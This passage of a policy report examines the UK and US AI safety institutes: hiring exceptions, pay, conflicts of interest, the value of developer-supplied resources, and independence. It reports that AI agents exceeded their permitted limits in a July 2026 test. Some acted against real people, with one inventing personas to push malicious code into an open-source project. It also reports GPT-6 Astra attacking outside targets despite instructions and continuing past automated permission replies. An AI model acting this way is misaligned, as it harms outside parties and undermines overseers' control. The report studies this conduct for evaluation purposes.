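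Under the agreements that the centre announced with developers in May 2026, evaluators from across the government "may participate" in testing and regularly give feedback through the taskforce. NIST says that developers frequently supply models with reduced or no safeguards for these evaluations. The taskforce is not an ordinary secondment scheme. NIST does not say that anyone moves to the centre for a fixed period, and some experts may join a single test and then return to their usual work.

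Federal conflict-of-interest law already covers these evaluators as government employees. An official who owns shares in Google, for example, could not normally help test a Google model if the result would directly affect the shares' value. But the law is about private financial interests, and an agency can have interests that are not financial. The NSA protects American networks and also spies on foreign ones. An NSA expert who finds that a model is good at breaking into computers may see it as both a danger and a useful tool.

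Developers have reason to care about this because, according to NIST, one of the taskforce's official goals is to distribute findings to national security agencies "for use in their mission space".

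## Recruitment from AI developers and pay above civil-service rates

Secondees go back to their employers, so an institute that wants a lasting technical team has to hire its own. The UK institute has done this by departing from civil-service norms on recruitment and pay. The US centre competes for the same people with much less money, and its best-known recruit from a developer held the job for four days.

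### Hiring without open competition

British civil-service jobs normally go to the best candidate in a fair and open competition. The Civil Service Commission, which enforces this rule, can make exceptions under section 12 of the Constitutional Reform and Governance Act 2010 if the needs of the civil service justify them, or if they let someone take part in a government employment scheme. An institute recruiting machine-learning researchers would rely on the first ground.

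The Civil Service Commission's *Supporting urgent and specialist recruitment to meet a government priority* (2026) explains how the institute came to use these exceptions. The institute approached the Commission in 2024 because it needed to recruit faster, as leading AI specialists were used to starting a job about a week after applying. DSIT, then the institute's parent department, argued in its business case that the team had to start work quickly to meet an urgent goal and that the rest of government did not have people with the skills it needed.

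The Commission and the institute then piloted "class approvals". The Commission approves a type of role and a method of recruitment in advance, and the institute can appoint people who fit, apparently without arguing each case. The conditions include several technical and behavioural interviews for each candidate. The institute also reports to the Commission, which monitors whether it keeps to the conditions. The first approvals covered a small number of people. As the institute's reporting improved, the Commission expanded the pilot and raised the number of exceptions DSIT could use. It has since offered class approvals to other organisations.

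Hiring by exception removes the open competition but keeps the assessment. According to the AI Security Institute's careers page, *Shape the UK's response to frontier AI*, candidates for technical jobs submit a CV and a short statement, take one or two skills tests, such as a coding exercise, and have two to four interviews. Someone hired by exception probably goes through much the same process. People who would have applied if they had known about the job lose out. That matters in a field as small as AI safety, where an institute recruiting quickly will find it easiest to hire people its staff already know.

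The institute also uses open competition. The AI Security Institute's 2025 notice, *Research Scientist- Strategic Awareness*, lists a permanent post to be filled on merit through fair and open competition. The Commission describes exceptions as a way to get specialist skills "for a fixed period". The institute may therefore use exceptions to bring people in quickly on limited terms and competitions to fill its permanent posts. The Commission does not say how many people arrived by either route.

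The Commission publishes every exception to open competition that it approves at Pay Band 2 of the senior civil service (directors) and above. Most of the institute's researchers are probably well below that rank, judging by their base salaries. Outsiders can therefore find out whether the government appointed a director without competition, but not how many of the people testing models it hired that way.

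The Commission calls the pilot successful, and Jade Leung, then the institute's chief technology officer, credited it with bringing in "world-class AI specialists". Neither said how long the institute now takes to hire someone. Their accounts are good evidence of the rules, but both had an interest in presenting the results favourably.

The institute can also hire people of almost any nationality for technical jobs and sponsor their visas, whereas its non-technical staff must meet the usual civil-service nationality rules. Security vetting limits who can be hired, however. The standard "security clearance" usually requires at least two years' recent residence in Britain, and the highest level usually requires ten. The Strategic Awareness post required the standard clearance, so a researcher arriving from San Francisco could have joined the institute but would probably have had to wait two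 years for that job.

### The technical allowance

Because a hiring exception does not raise salaries, the institute also pays its specialists a technical allowance on top of a civil-service base salary. It tells applicants that the allowance is part of their regular pay and that they can spend it as they like. It also places these jobs outside the government's pay framework for digital and data staff, arguing that they need deeper expertise in frontier AI.

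The institute's notices from 2025 and 2026 list the same five levels with the same total pay, but divide that pay differently between base and allowance.

| Level | Total, both years | Base, 2025 | Base, 2026 | Allowance, 2025 | Allowance, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | £65,000–£75,000 | £35,720 | £39,850 | £29,280–£39,280 | £25,150–£35,150 |
| 4 | £85,000–£95,000 | £42,495 | £47,355 | £42,505–£52,505 | £37,645–£47,645 |
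| 5 | £105,000–£115,000 | £55,805 | £61,620 | £49,195–£59,195 | £43,380–£53,380 |
| 6 | £125,000–£135,000 | £68,770 | £74,605 | £56,230–£66,230 | £50,395–£60,395 |
| 7 | £145,000 | £68,770 | £74,605 | £76,230 | £70,395 |

In 2025 the allowance was larger than a level 7 researcher's base pay. By 2026 the base for that level had risen by £5,835 and the allowance had fallen by the same amount. At every level, base salaries rose by between 8 and 12 per cent and the allowance fell by the same amount in pounds. A researcher joining in 2026 therefore got the same cash offer as one who joined at the same level in 2025, although prices had risen.

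Moving pay from the allowance to base salary did increase pension contributions. The AI Security Institute contributes 28.97 per cent of base salary to an employee's pension and nothing on the allowance. At level 7 on the 2026 scale, that is £21,613 a year, compared with £42,007 if the institute paid the same rate on the whole £145,000. The 2025 base would have earned £19,923 at that rate, so the move added about £1,690 a year. This may not matter much to a recruit who expects to return to industry in two years, but someone considering a career in government has more reason to care.

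The gap with ordinary civil-service pay is clearest within the AI Security Institute. *AISI Pay and Reward Lead*, a 2026 job notice, offered £44,620 for a middle-ranking official to work on staff pay, including the technical allowance, but the official would not receive an allowance. A level 4 researcher has a similar base salary of £47,355 but earns £85,000 to £95,000 before tax, roughly twice as much as the official. The official gets a better pension relative to pay, because the department's contribution of £12,926 is 29 per cent of the salary, while its contribution for a level 7 researcher is 15 per cent.

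Pay at developers is harder to reduce to one number because many researchers receive shares as well as a salary. Developers advertise salary ranges for particular jobs, but the value of the shares depends on their price when the holder can sell them. For someone who joined a fast-growing developer early, the shares may be worth far more than the salary, so comparing advertised salaries would understate what that person gives up by joining the institute.

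The institute evidently thinks £145,000 is not enough to keep its best people, since it created a post to work on pay. In the notice for that post, it described a labour market that "looks very different from most of the Civil Service" and called pay and retention top priorities for its director and chief technical officer. The official would help develop "non-standard reward approaches" and prepare difficult pay cases for senior leaders.

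### Who has come from the developers

The institute reported having more than 30 technical researchers in May 2024 and over 100 technical staff in July 2026. This is a net gain of two to three people a month, and total hiring must have been higher to replace those who left. The institute does not appear to publish a breakdown of their previous employers. It claimed in a job notice to employ "senior alumni from OpenAI, Google DeepMind" but did not give numbers, and some of them may have left those companies years before joining.

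When recruiting, the institute also calls itself the largest and best-funded team of its kind in the world, with direct lines to the Prime Minister's office. Its budget is certainly several times that of the US centre. It promises access to several companies' unreleased models, which developers' accounts confirm, and "ample compute", which outsiders cannot check. The access is probably its best selling point, because a researcher at OpenAI can study OpenAI's unreleased models in depth but not those of its competitors.

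The best-documented recruit is Geoffrey Irving, who joined in April 2024 and became the institute's chief scientist. According to *Geoffrey Irving*, a biography published by the AI safety non-profit LawZero, he led the Scalable Alignment Team at DeepMind and, before that, the Reflection Team at OpenAI. He had also co-led a project at Google Brain on using neural networks to prove theorems. This matches his own account, although he may well have supplied the biography too.

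In *Why I joined AISI*, Irving gave two main reasons for leaving industry. First, he thought safety was progressing too slowly compared with AI. Every technical approach he knew of had major problems to solve before anyone could rely on it, and market pressure pushed companies to put speed ahead of caution. He wanted governments to understand the risks well enough to help coordinate something safer. Second, he thought he could have more influence at the institute than on a developer's safety team, because very few senior researchers did technical work close to policy. He asked many people for advice, and all but one thought the institute was the better choice.

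Irving also had a more personal reason for moving to government. He believed that safety work inside a developer both makes AI safer and speeds up its development. He thought the benefits outweighed the harm in many cases, but he found the arguments "uneasy to live in day to day", and the move was a relief to him.

He did not mention pay. The essay appeared on the institute's website and ended by inviting readers to apply, so it was unlikely to dwell on the drawbacks. The passage about his doubts is more believable than the praise for his colleagues, because a recruiter would not have needed it. His case shows that the institute could attract a senior researcher who had worked at two leading developers, but it is poor evidence of what would attract an engineer ten years younger who still needs to get a mortgage and has not yet sold any shares.

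The US institute made a similar appointment in the same month. Paul Christiano, who took charge of developing its tests, had led alignment research at OpenAI before leaving to found a non-profit. Axios (2024) quoted the Commerce Secretary, Gina Raimondo, on the need for "the top talent our nation has to offer", and warned that staff alone would not achieve the administration's aims.

Senior staff can also come from government. In 2025 the UK institute hired its interim director, Adam Beaumont, from GCHQ, Britain's signals-intelligence agency, where he had been chief AI officer. Transformer expected the appointment to strengthen the institute's links with the intelligence services (*UK AISI hires ex-GCHQ AI chief as interim director*). Beaumont brought knowledge of national security that few people at a developer would have, and he did not come from a company whose models the institute tests.

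### American pay limits and hiring rules

The ordinary ceiling on career US federal salaries is a little under $200,000 a year. At the exchange rate used earlier for the institutes' budgets, the UK institute's top package of £145,000 is about $193,000, so the two limits are close. The US limit is a greater obstacle to recruitment, because most leading developers are American and pay American salaries.

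The US centre's budget may be a tighter limit than the legal pay ceiling. If it paid 30 employees $195,000 each, salaries alone would cost about $5.9 million, more than half of its $10 million appropriation. The rest would have to cover benefits, computing and everything else. Raising the ceiling without raising the budget would let the centre pay a few people more by employing fewer people overall.

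Organisations with different politics agree that federal hiring is a problem. The America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to President Trump, blames burdensome procedures, uncompetitive pay and unattractive jobs in *Building AI Readiness in the U.S. Government* (2026). The Federation of American Scientists argues in *A National AI Laboratory to Support the Administration’s AI Agenda* that federal rules make it difficult for the Commerce Department to recruit technical specialists quickly and keep them. The Institute for Law & AI adds that hiring typically takes months. It warns that permanently employing hundreds of specialists on competitive salaries would be prohibitively expensive, so it prefers to call some of them in only during a crisis.

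Federal agencies can fill some jobs outside the usual competitive procedure through the "excepted service", the nearest American equivalent of a section 12 exception. OPM, the federal human-resources agency, can also approve higher salaries for posts that are hard to fill. For a small number of critical posts, it can approve pay up to a cabinet secretary's salary, about $250,000. The America First Policy Institute wants the government to use both powers more. It is unclear how much the US centre has used them.

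The think tank also proposes a "Tech Force Reserve", through which technical specialists could serve the government without interrupting their private careers. Reservists would presumably keep their ordinary jobs, which would avoid the pay problem. But if a reservist worked for a developer, the main difficulty with seconded staff would return.

The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, wants Congress to create a foundation linked to NIST that would bring in private money and could pay for "talent pipelines" and partnerships with industry. This could help the centre find people it can't afford to train. The foundation would need rules on donors, because some of the companies with the most money to give make the models the centre tests.

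The security of a federal job could also make up for some of the lost salary, but the US institute's first employees had little of it. Fortune reported in February 2025 that most of them were still on probation, typically the first year of a federal job, when the administration began laying off probationary staff. The institute survived, but a researcher who had left a developer's salary for a stable public post could reasonably have felt misled. More recently, NIST has listed the centre's agent security team as not hiring.

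### The removal of Collin Burns

In April 2026 the Commerce Department chose Collin Burns, who had worked at OpenAI and then Anthropic, to direct the US centre. He reportedly gave up equity in Anthropic to take the job. Within days the department replaced him with Chris Fall, a former Energy Department official.

In the Commerce Department's account, the gentler of two, it picked Fall while Burns was still completing the paperwork to join, so Burns never quite started (Mitchell, 2026, *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher*). An official thanked Burns for his willingness to serve and said the department had decided to move in a different direction.

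MeriTalk relays a harsher account from the Washington Post, which reported that Burns was asked to resign after the White House realised he had worked for Anthropic. The company was then in a legal battle with the administration. It had told the Pentagon that it could not use Anthropic's models for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons, and the Secretary of War had declared the company a risk to the military's supply chain. Goldman (2026), in *Trump’s AI policy team came into office opposing everything Biden did*, also reports complaints from unnamed officials that nobody had told them about the appointment.

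The two versions could both be true, because a person can begin a federal job before completing all the formalities. The dispute with Anthropic is the more convincing explanation for the reversal, since the department has not offered another. But the officials' complaint suggests that the White House may have resented both his former employer and the surprise.

In a letter of 13 August, Khanna (2026), the senior Democrat on the House select committee on China, asked the Commerce Secretary to justify the decision and wrote that Burns had lasted four days. Fall had also left by then, after about three months. Axios reported that Fall had resigned, while Khanna, citing press reports, wrote that the White House had removed him too. Fall had come from MITRE, a non-profit research organisation, so ties to a developer can't explain why he left.

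A director who had recently worked for Anthropic had a conflict of interest, because the centre tests Anthropic's models. Ethics rules have ordinary remedies for this, and none of these accounts suggests that Burns broke a rule or refused to comply with one. The episode is therefore likely to hurt recruitment. A researcher at a developer considering a senior job at the centre now has to ask whether her employer might fall out with the administration, and whether she could get her shares back if it did.

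### Shares and former employers

In the United States, the criminal conflict-of-interest law that covers borrowed staff also applies to permanent employees, who must generally stay out of tests that would affect their own investments or those of a spouse or minor child. The exemption for small holdings in publicly traded companies does not cover shares in private ones. Private shares are also often hard to sell quickly, so a recruit who holds them may have to choose between giving them up and staying out of much of the centre's work.

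Under a second rule, on loyalty, a federal official should normally stay out of specific matters involving a former employer for a year after leaving it if a reasonable person would doubt the official's impartiality. The agency can authorise the official to take part. Burns had joined Anthropic in December 2024, more than a year before his appointment, so the rule would have applied to Anthropic but probably not to OpenAI. Without authorisation, the new director would have had to leave specific matters involving Anthropic to somebody else, although it was one of only two developers with announced testing agreements with the centre that April.

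British rules are less specific. Directly employed researchers are civil servants, so they must follow the Civil Service Code, which requires integrity and impartiality. They must also declare any shares or other business interests that they could advance through their official position, and follow their department's instructions on handling them. They don't automatically have to sell their shares, but a manager could tell a researcher to give up her shares in a developer or move her to tests of another company's models.

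The UK institute has not published how it applies this. Its 2026 notice for technical recruits does not mention shares in AI developers or recusal from testing a former employer's models. The institute may cover both in contracts or internal policies, but a published rule would help its credibility, because it openly advertises its recruits' former employers.

### Moving from an institute to a developer

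Elizabeth Kelly, the first director of the US institute, made the clearest move in the other direction, from government to a developer. She left the institute in February 2025, about a year after her appointment, and later joined Anthropic to lead its work on "beneficial deployments". Under her, the institute had reached its testing agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic (Insurance Journal, 2025). Goldman describes her as one of several former Biden officials hired by Anthropic, and suggests that these appointments may have worsened the company's relations with the Trump administration.

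American law did not stop Kelly from taking the job at Anthropic. Like borrowed staff, former officials may never represent a new employer to the government in specific matters on which they did substantial work. For two years, the ban also covers specific matters that were merely under their responsibility towards the end of their service. Some senior officials also may not lobby their old agency at all for a year. Kelly could therefore run a programme at Anthropic, but she would have taken a legal risk by negotiating with her old institute over the testing agreement it had signed under her.

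Permanent officials, like borrowed staff, must recuse themselves while negotiating a job elsewhere. For testers, this rule matters more than the restrictions that apply after they leave, because a tester hoping for an offer could do a company a favour while still in government. There is no sign that Kelly did so.

Under Britain's Business Appointment Rules, departing civil servants may need permission to take an outside job, for up to two years after leaving in the most senior cases. The government can impose a waiting period, forbid lobbying or restrict the person's work. Officials who have seen confidential information belonging to a new employer's competitors face particular scrutiny, and many of the institute's testers fit that description. For example, someone who has spent months studying how Anthropic's filters fail would have knowledge that could be useful to OpenAI or Google DeepMind.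 But the rules vary by grade, and the government has few sanctions once a person has left.

Several prominent people have left the UK institute or stepped back, with no clear pattern of moves to developers. Nitarshan Rajkumar, one of its founders, left the civil service in August 2024 after two years, according to UKTN's *AI Safety Institute co-creator leaves civil service* (2024). By November 2026 the institute listed Irving as its former chief scientist and Yarin Gal, a professor, as its former research director, without giving a new employer for either. Leung gave up her full-time post as chief technology officer at the end of September 2026 for personal reasons. The Cabinet Office announced that she would become the institute's vice-chair and take a part-time fellowship at Stanford University's Hoover Institution.

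Losing a chief scientist and a chief technology officer harms the institute wherever they go next. In late November, a month after the Treasury promised the institute another £120 million, its careers page listed no openings for researchers. The institute was still inviting expressions of interest in work on controlling future AI agents, at the same maximum salary of £145,000.

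## How much the in-kind resources added to the institutes' capacity

Most of what the UK institute (AISI) publishes does not depend on a developer's permission. The AISI blog carried about 40 posts between January and late October 2026. Judging by their titles and summaries, fewer than a dozen required non-public access to a model or to information about a company's safeguards. The others dealt with free testing software, grants, agreements with foreign governments, open models and how people use chatbots. But the posts that required such access include the April results that ministers cited when they warned businesses about AI cyber-attacks, and most of the institute's findings about the strongest models.

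### Results that needed a developer's consent

The institutes' joint tests of late 2024 are now mainly of historical interest. Each institute ran its own tests on the same unreleased model, so they could compare methods as well as results. AISI published the findings on Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet four weeks after the model's release, about twice as long as it took with OpenAI's o1. There was not yet much danger to find, since earlier that year the best models could barely complete beginner-level hacking tasks. The institutes therefore probably gained more practice in testing than warning about risks.

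Access became more useful with repetition, because the UK institute could compare successive models and see improvements that a single test could not have revealed. Computer Weekly's *AI safeguards improving, says UK government-backed body* describes the institute's first trends report, from December 2025, which drew on two years of testing. Over several generations of models, the time the institute's testers needed to find a universal jailbreak, one that works on many kinds of forbidden request, rose from minutes to several hours.

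AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports two kinds of test of the model, which Anthropic announced on 7 April 2026. In the first, a model has to find a weakness in a computer system and use it to retrieve hidden data. Mythos Preview succeeded 73 per cent of the time on expert-level tasks, which no model had completed before April 2025. In the second, a model has to carry out a whole attack on a simulated network, known as a cyber range. The range, called The Last Ones, has 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a human expert 20 hours. Mythos Preview finished it in three of ten attempts and completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for Claude Opus 4.6, the next best model.

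The range had no active defenders, and setting off alarms carried no penalty. The result therefore applies to small, weakly defended networks that an attacker has already entered. Mythos Preview failed on a second range, Cooling Tower, which simulates an attack on industrial equipment.

A month later, the model had also solved Cooling Tower, after Anthropic gave the institute a newer checkpoint (a later saved version of the same model). According to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, the newer checkpoint finished The Last Ones in six of ten attempts and Cooling Tower in three of ten. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 finished The Last Ones in three of ten. With so few attempts, the rise from three to six between checkpoints could easily be luck, but the first solutions of Cooling Tower are harder to explain that way. Only a tester that the developer kept supplying with new versions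 could have seen the change.

The institute also estimated the length, in human working time, of the longest hacking tasks that models could complete reliably. In November 2025 it estimated that this length was doubling every eight months, and by February 2026 every 4.7 months. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded both trends, and the test could barely measure their limits. Mythos Preview solved all six of the longest tasks on every attempt, despite a cap of 2.5 million tokens per task that the institute had set to keep results comparable over the years.

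Early access was less helpful for checking GPT-5.5's safeguards. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026), OpenAI said that it had fixed a problem with the safeguards, and that outside testers it had engaged confirmed that the final version blocked every serious cyber jailbreak they had verified. The UK institute had access to the model but could not properly test that final version, so the public had only OpenAI's word that the fix worked.

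In July 2026 the institute's staff were comparing two cyber ranges by running seven models on them, 122 times in all. They had given the models open internet access so that they could download tools, and had switched off the filters that developers use to block hacking. On 28 July the institute's security team noticed unusual data leaving one test machine, and staff went through the runs. AISI's *Incident Report*, published in August, says that in ten of them agents had gone beyond the test and acted against real people and organisations, in 19 separate ways.

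In the worst case, an agent tried to get malicious code into an open-source project and invented several people to pressure the maintainer into accepting it. The maintainer refused. Agents also sent harmful files to strangers, and one left public messages offering to work with other agents on the same task. Some of those agents later found and used the accounts it had left behind. The institute has found no resulting harm.

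Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 actions, in nine of its 43 runs. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, in one of its 35 runs. Most of the actions were part of one agent's sustained effort, and some later agents built on what earlier ones had left, so these figures don't establish that Mythos 5 misbehaves a fifth of the time. The institute had also set up some runs incorrectly, which led the agent to believe it could not succeed within the rules. But some agents broke the rules even when they had what they needed to succeed honestly.

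This finding depended on the developers in a way that the 2024 tests did not, because both companies had let the institute switch off their filters and the exact configurations tested were never on sale. An outside researcher who gave the public versions the same task would probably have triggered those filters first.

The institute then used the accident as the basis for a test of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. It built simulations of a difficult hacking challenge in which internet access appeared to have been left on by mistake and earlier attempts had failed. Other AI models simulated the internet, so Astra could not reach real systems. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), published at the model's release on 3 September, includes the institute's first results. Astra attacked targets outside its task in 60 of 499 runs when the instructions did not mention the internet, and in 2 of 500 when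 they more explicitly ruled it out.

On 28 September the institute published a comparison with older models. Astra completed an attack on outside software in 29.2 per cent of runs, GPT-5.6 Sol in 6.3 per cent and GPT-5.5 in none, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026). Astra's rate is well above the 12 per cent implied by the system card, probably because the institute had changed the scenarios or the way it counted. The ranking of the three models is therefore safer to use than any one percentage.

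In this test the institute could also read Astra's reasoning, which showed that the model often considered the limits on what it was allowed to do and then exceeded them. It often asked for permission, received an automated reply, and sometimes carried on after noting that the reply was automated. But it also often suspected that its surroundings were simulated. If it attacked only because it thought the network was simulated, the results are much weaker evidence of what it would do on a live one. The institute was still investigating this when OpenAI released the model.

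### What the institutes can learn without asking

The institutes can test open-weight models thoroughly without anyone's consent. In 2026, AISI found that two Chinese open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, were about as good at hacking as closed models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025 the gap had been six to ten months. In July, AISI and the US centre tested Kimi K3, another Chinese model, and found that it trailed the leading American closed models.

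In October the institute also studied whether leaving dangerous material out of the training data of open protein models would keep them safe. It found that this worked, but that further training could undo it. Testers need a model's weights to run this experiment, so open models can be more useful for research than a closed model lent by a company.

The lag of four to seven months gives a rough idea of what access to closed models adds. An institute that could test only open models would learn about a new hacking ability perhaps half a year after the leading companies' models had it. But the lag overstates the value of pre-release access, because without it the institute could still test most closed models on the day they went on sale, only a week or so later than it does now. Pre-release access matters far more when a developer never sells the model to the public, as with Mythos Preview,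 or sells only a version that refuses the requests a tester most needs to make.

GPT-6.2 Astra, one of the two models that broke into the Zero Energy range, is an example. According to TRT Haber's *OpenAI'ın yeni yapay zeka modeli İngiltere'nin en gelişmiş siber testini beş saatte*, OpenAI had put the model on sale two weeks before the institute announced the result on 1 December, and said that the institute had tested a pre-release version. A typical successful run took about 15 hours. If timing had been the only obstacle, the institute could have bought access on release day and finished its runs well before 1 December. But the public version has safeguards against hacking and would probably have refused, so the important part of OpenAI's contribution was a version without those safeguards.

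### A money estimate for the UK institute

One way to value an in-kind resource is to estimate what the institute would have to pay for it on the open market. Rough estimates are possible for forgone pay, computing and the use of models. The government has not published most of the quantities involved, so the figures below are assumptions unless stated otherwise. They are meant to show the likely order of magnitude for one year.

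For forgone pay, the calculation is

*technical staff × share who could work for a developer × difference in annual pay.*

The institute reports over 100 technical staff, so the estimate uses 100. Their average pay is assumed to be £110,000, near the middle of the institute's salary scale. Developers are assumed to pay similar people £180,000, £300,000 or £500,000, including shares, which leaves gaps of £70,000, £190,000 and £390,000. The second term is necessary because some of the institute's researchers would otherwise work at a university, perhaps for less money, rather than for a developer. The estimate excludes pensions on both sides.

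For computing, it is

*GPU-hours × rental price.*

The institute's share of the national AI supercomputers is not public. The low case assumes 1 million GPU-hours a year, as much as the government offers a single start-up. The middle and high cases assume 2.5 million and 5 million, or about 5 and 10 per cent of what Isambard-AI could provide. Even the low case would cover several exercises the size of one measured part of OpenAI's automated attacks on Astra's safeguards, which OpenAI estimates took 200,000 GPU-hours on an older type of chip. The assumed rental price runs from £2 an hour to £9, and the higher figure is close to Amazon's list price in 2024.

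For the use of models, it is

*runs × tokens per run × price per token.*

List prices are a poor guide to what the institute's model runs cost. *GPT-6 Astra* (Willison, 2026) gives that model's price as $10 per million input tokens and $50 per million output tokens. At those rates, the 73.1 million tokens in a typical GPT-6.2 Astra run on Zero Energy would cost between $731 and $3,655. The institute put the cost at $168, or about $2.30 per million tokens, according to Help Net Security. GPT-6.2 Astra may have a different list price, but the main reason for the gap is probably that an agent rereads the record of its own work at every step, and developers usually charge much less for text the model has already processed.

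The low and middle cases therefore use $2.30 per million tokens, and the high case uses $5. The number of runs is largely a guess. The institute used about 1,000 runs for the two versions of the Astra simulation in the system card, but only ten per model on The Last Ones. The middle case of 40,000 runs a year would allow 2,000 for each of 20 model versions. The estimate converts dollars at the rate used earlier for the institutes' budgets, about $1.33 to the pound.

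| Resource | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forgone pay | 100 × 50% × £70,000 = £3.5m | 100 × 75% × £190,000 = £14.3m | 100 × 100% × £390,000 = £39m |
| Computing | 1m hours × £2 = £2m | 2.5m hours × £4 = £10m | 5m hours × £9 = £45m |
| Model use | 10,000 runs × 5m tokens = £0.1m | 40,000 runs × 20m tokens = £1.4m | 100,000 runs × 50m tokens = £18.8m |
| Total | £5.6m | £25.6m | £102.8m |
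| Share of a £66m annual budget | 8% | 39% | 156% |

In the middle case, the institute has in-kind resources worth about £26 million a year, which adds roughly two-fifths to its £66 million annual budget. The high case is better read as a ceiling than as a serious possibility, because it requires every assumption to be generous. If the extra £120 million the government promised in October raises the annual budget, all three percentages will fall.

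Little of the middle total comes from the developers. The institute's staff contribute more than half by accepting lower pay, and taxpayers contribute most of the rest through the supercomputers. The developers contribute £1.4 million of model use, which is about 2 per cent of the budget and which the government could easily afford to pay for itself. If the institute already pays for its tokens, the developers' share is zero.

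The estimate is biased upward because it values everything at the market price, and an institute that had to rent 2.5 million GPU-hours would probably manage with fewer. But it also leaves out the time that developers' engineers spend preparing special versions of models, as well as people on loan, since job notices don't show who pays them. These omissions lower the estimate. It also excludes company money and credits for the Alignment Project and the AI Biosecurity Lab, because the institute can't use them for its own tests.

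### Why pre-release access has no place in the total

The table has no line for unreleased models because they have no market price, and there is little substitute for them. The government could spend a large sum training its own model and still learn very little about Anthropic's.

The more serious difficulty is that access has no fixed value even in principle. Write *A* for access, *S* for staff and *C* for computing, including tokens. The institute's output is then something like

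*O(S, C) + P(A, S, C),*

where *O* is work on models that anyone can obtain and *P* is work that needs something only a developer can supply. If any one of *A*, *S* and *C* is zero, so is *P*. Economists call such resources complements, because each is worth more when there is more of the others. Someone who asked what the institute would lose without access would answer *P*. But it would also lose *P* without staff, and again without computing. Adding up the three losses would count the same findings three times.

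The cybersecurity test Zero Energy shows how much work has to be done before model access is useful. The institute spent five months building it, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*, with help from the security company SpecterOps. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre helped review the design. If only two researchers on £110,000 a year worked on it throughout, their salaries came to about £92,000. The tokens for the 23 successful runs cost about £5,000, assuming that average costs were close to the medians of $168 for GPT-6.2 Astra's 12 runs and $429 for GPT-6 Astra's 11. If the institute had started building the test only when OpenAI supplied GPT-6.2 Astra, the model would have been on sale for months before the test was ready.

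Even so, five months of preparation gave the institute less time than it had hoped. It had predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve the range, but GPT-6.2 Astra solved it at the first attempt. Mathur reports in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* that a setup error also put the models further inside the network than intended. The institute now has to build harder tests faster, which requires staff rather than more model access, since more access would only use up the existing tests sooner.

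Tokens matter in a similar way. Mythos Preview was still making progress on The Last Ones when it reached the 100-million-token limit, and AISI expected it to do better with more. An institute with the same model and a tenth of the tokens would have published a more reassuring result. The UK institute also seems to ration tokens. It gave several older models only five full-length attempts, after 10 or 15 shorter ones, and in 2026 it released a tool that stops a test once the result is precise enough.

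Access can also use up staff time. After the July incident, AISI stopped all related tests, cut off its staff from the most capable models, and reviewed every run. It then had to contact the people the agents had approached and rebuild its controls on internet access. Nobody had been monitoring the runs in real time. AISI admits that it had accepted the risk of open internet access for earlier models and was too slow to reconsider. A smaller institute with the same models might have noticed the incident later or missed it entirely.

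The table's figure for forgone pay also depends partly on access. Access to unreleased models helps the institute recruit, so if it lost that access permanently, some researchers would presumably want more money or leave. The £14 million therefore partly reflects how much the staff value access, and adding a separate sum for access would count that part twice.

The institute's findings are also more useful when other officials can act on them. The NCSC used the Zero Energy result to tell businesses to reassess their defences and to treat cyber-risk analyses from 2025 or earlier as probably out of date. An institute without such a partner could have run the same test and had much less effect. In Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*, Peter Haigh of the NCSC cautions that the test does not prove that AI can reliably break into any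 well-defended organisation, or that it could evade a competent security team.

### The US centre, with similar access and less money

The same method gives a smaller total for the US centre, but a larger share of its budget. If 20 of its roughly 30 people are technical, three-quarters of those could work for a developer, and each earns $170,000 a year instead of $500,000, together they give up about $5 million a year. If the centre runs 20 evaluations a year, each with 1,000 runs of 10 million tokens, model use adds about $0.5 million. The centre has no known allocation on a public supercomputer, so the total includes nothing for computing.

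The total of about $5.5 million is more than half of the centre's $10 million appropriation. The comparable British share, excluding the supercomputers, is about a quarter. Experts lent by other agencies would widen the difference, adding another $1 million if their help amounts to five full-time people at $200,000 each. These estimates for the centre are all less certain than the British ones, since even its headcount is inferred from press reports.

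The public record suggests that the UK institute has learned more than the US centre, although both have had similar access, at least to OpenAI's and Anthropic's models. Access therefore seems not to be what mattered most. The UK institute has built and published a series of cyber ranges, tracked hacking ability across several years of models, and turned an accident in July into a working test of a new model by early September. Much less is public from the US centre's 40 or more evaluations. Its best-known results include the flaws it found in ChatGPT Agent and its evaluations of DeepSeek's models, which needed no developer's consent.

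We would expect this pattern if access is of little use without staff and computing. It does not mean that the US centre is inefficient. The UK institute has between eight and nine times the US centre's appropriation, and nobody could show from the public record that it has produced eight or nine times as much. The joint assessment of Kimi K3 is mild evidence that the US centre's testers work to a similar standard when both teams test the same model, as they also did with Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1 in 2024. The centre may have too few testers to build a new range every few months.

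Any firmer comparison would be unreliable because some of the work is unpublished. The US centre has stopped publishing its research, and it does some of its testing in classified settings for agencies that have no reason to publicise the results. An evaluation that helped the NSA protect a government network, for example, would be very valuable but would not appear in the public record. The UK institute also withholds findings, particularly about biological weapons, and no British count of evaluations has been published to compare with the American one. Comparing counts would show little anyway, because one evaluation may be an afternoon's rerun of an old test and another may take months to prepare.

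## Whether reliance on developers compromised independence

The UK institute could probably afford to buy most of what developers give it. Its use of their models is worth about 2 per cent of its budget on the middle estimate. Access to unreleased models is much more valuable, because OpenAI or Anthropic can refuse it without giving a reason and nobody else can supply a substitute. An institute that depends on a company for this access might assess it leniently without being asked to.

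### Four tests of independence

An institute can be independent in some respects and not in others. It could reach honest conclusions about questions that a company chose for it, or choose its own questions and then withhold the answers. It therefore helps to divide independence into four parts and consider what would show that a developer had compromised each one.

| Part of independence | Evidence that a developer had compromised it |
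|---|---|
| Choosing what to test | The institute drops or avoids a test because a developer objects, or might |
| Reaching conclusions | The institute softens a verdict after a developer complains, without new evidence, or is consistently kinder than other testers of the same model |
| Publishing them | A developer blocks, delays or cuts a finding for reasons other than security |
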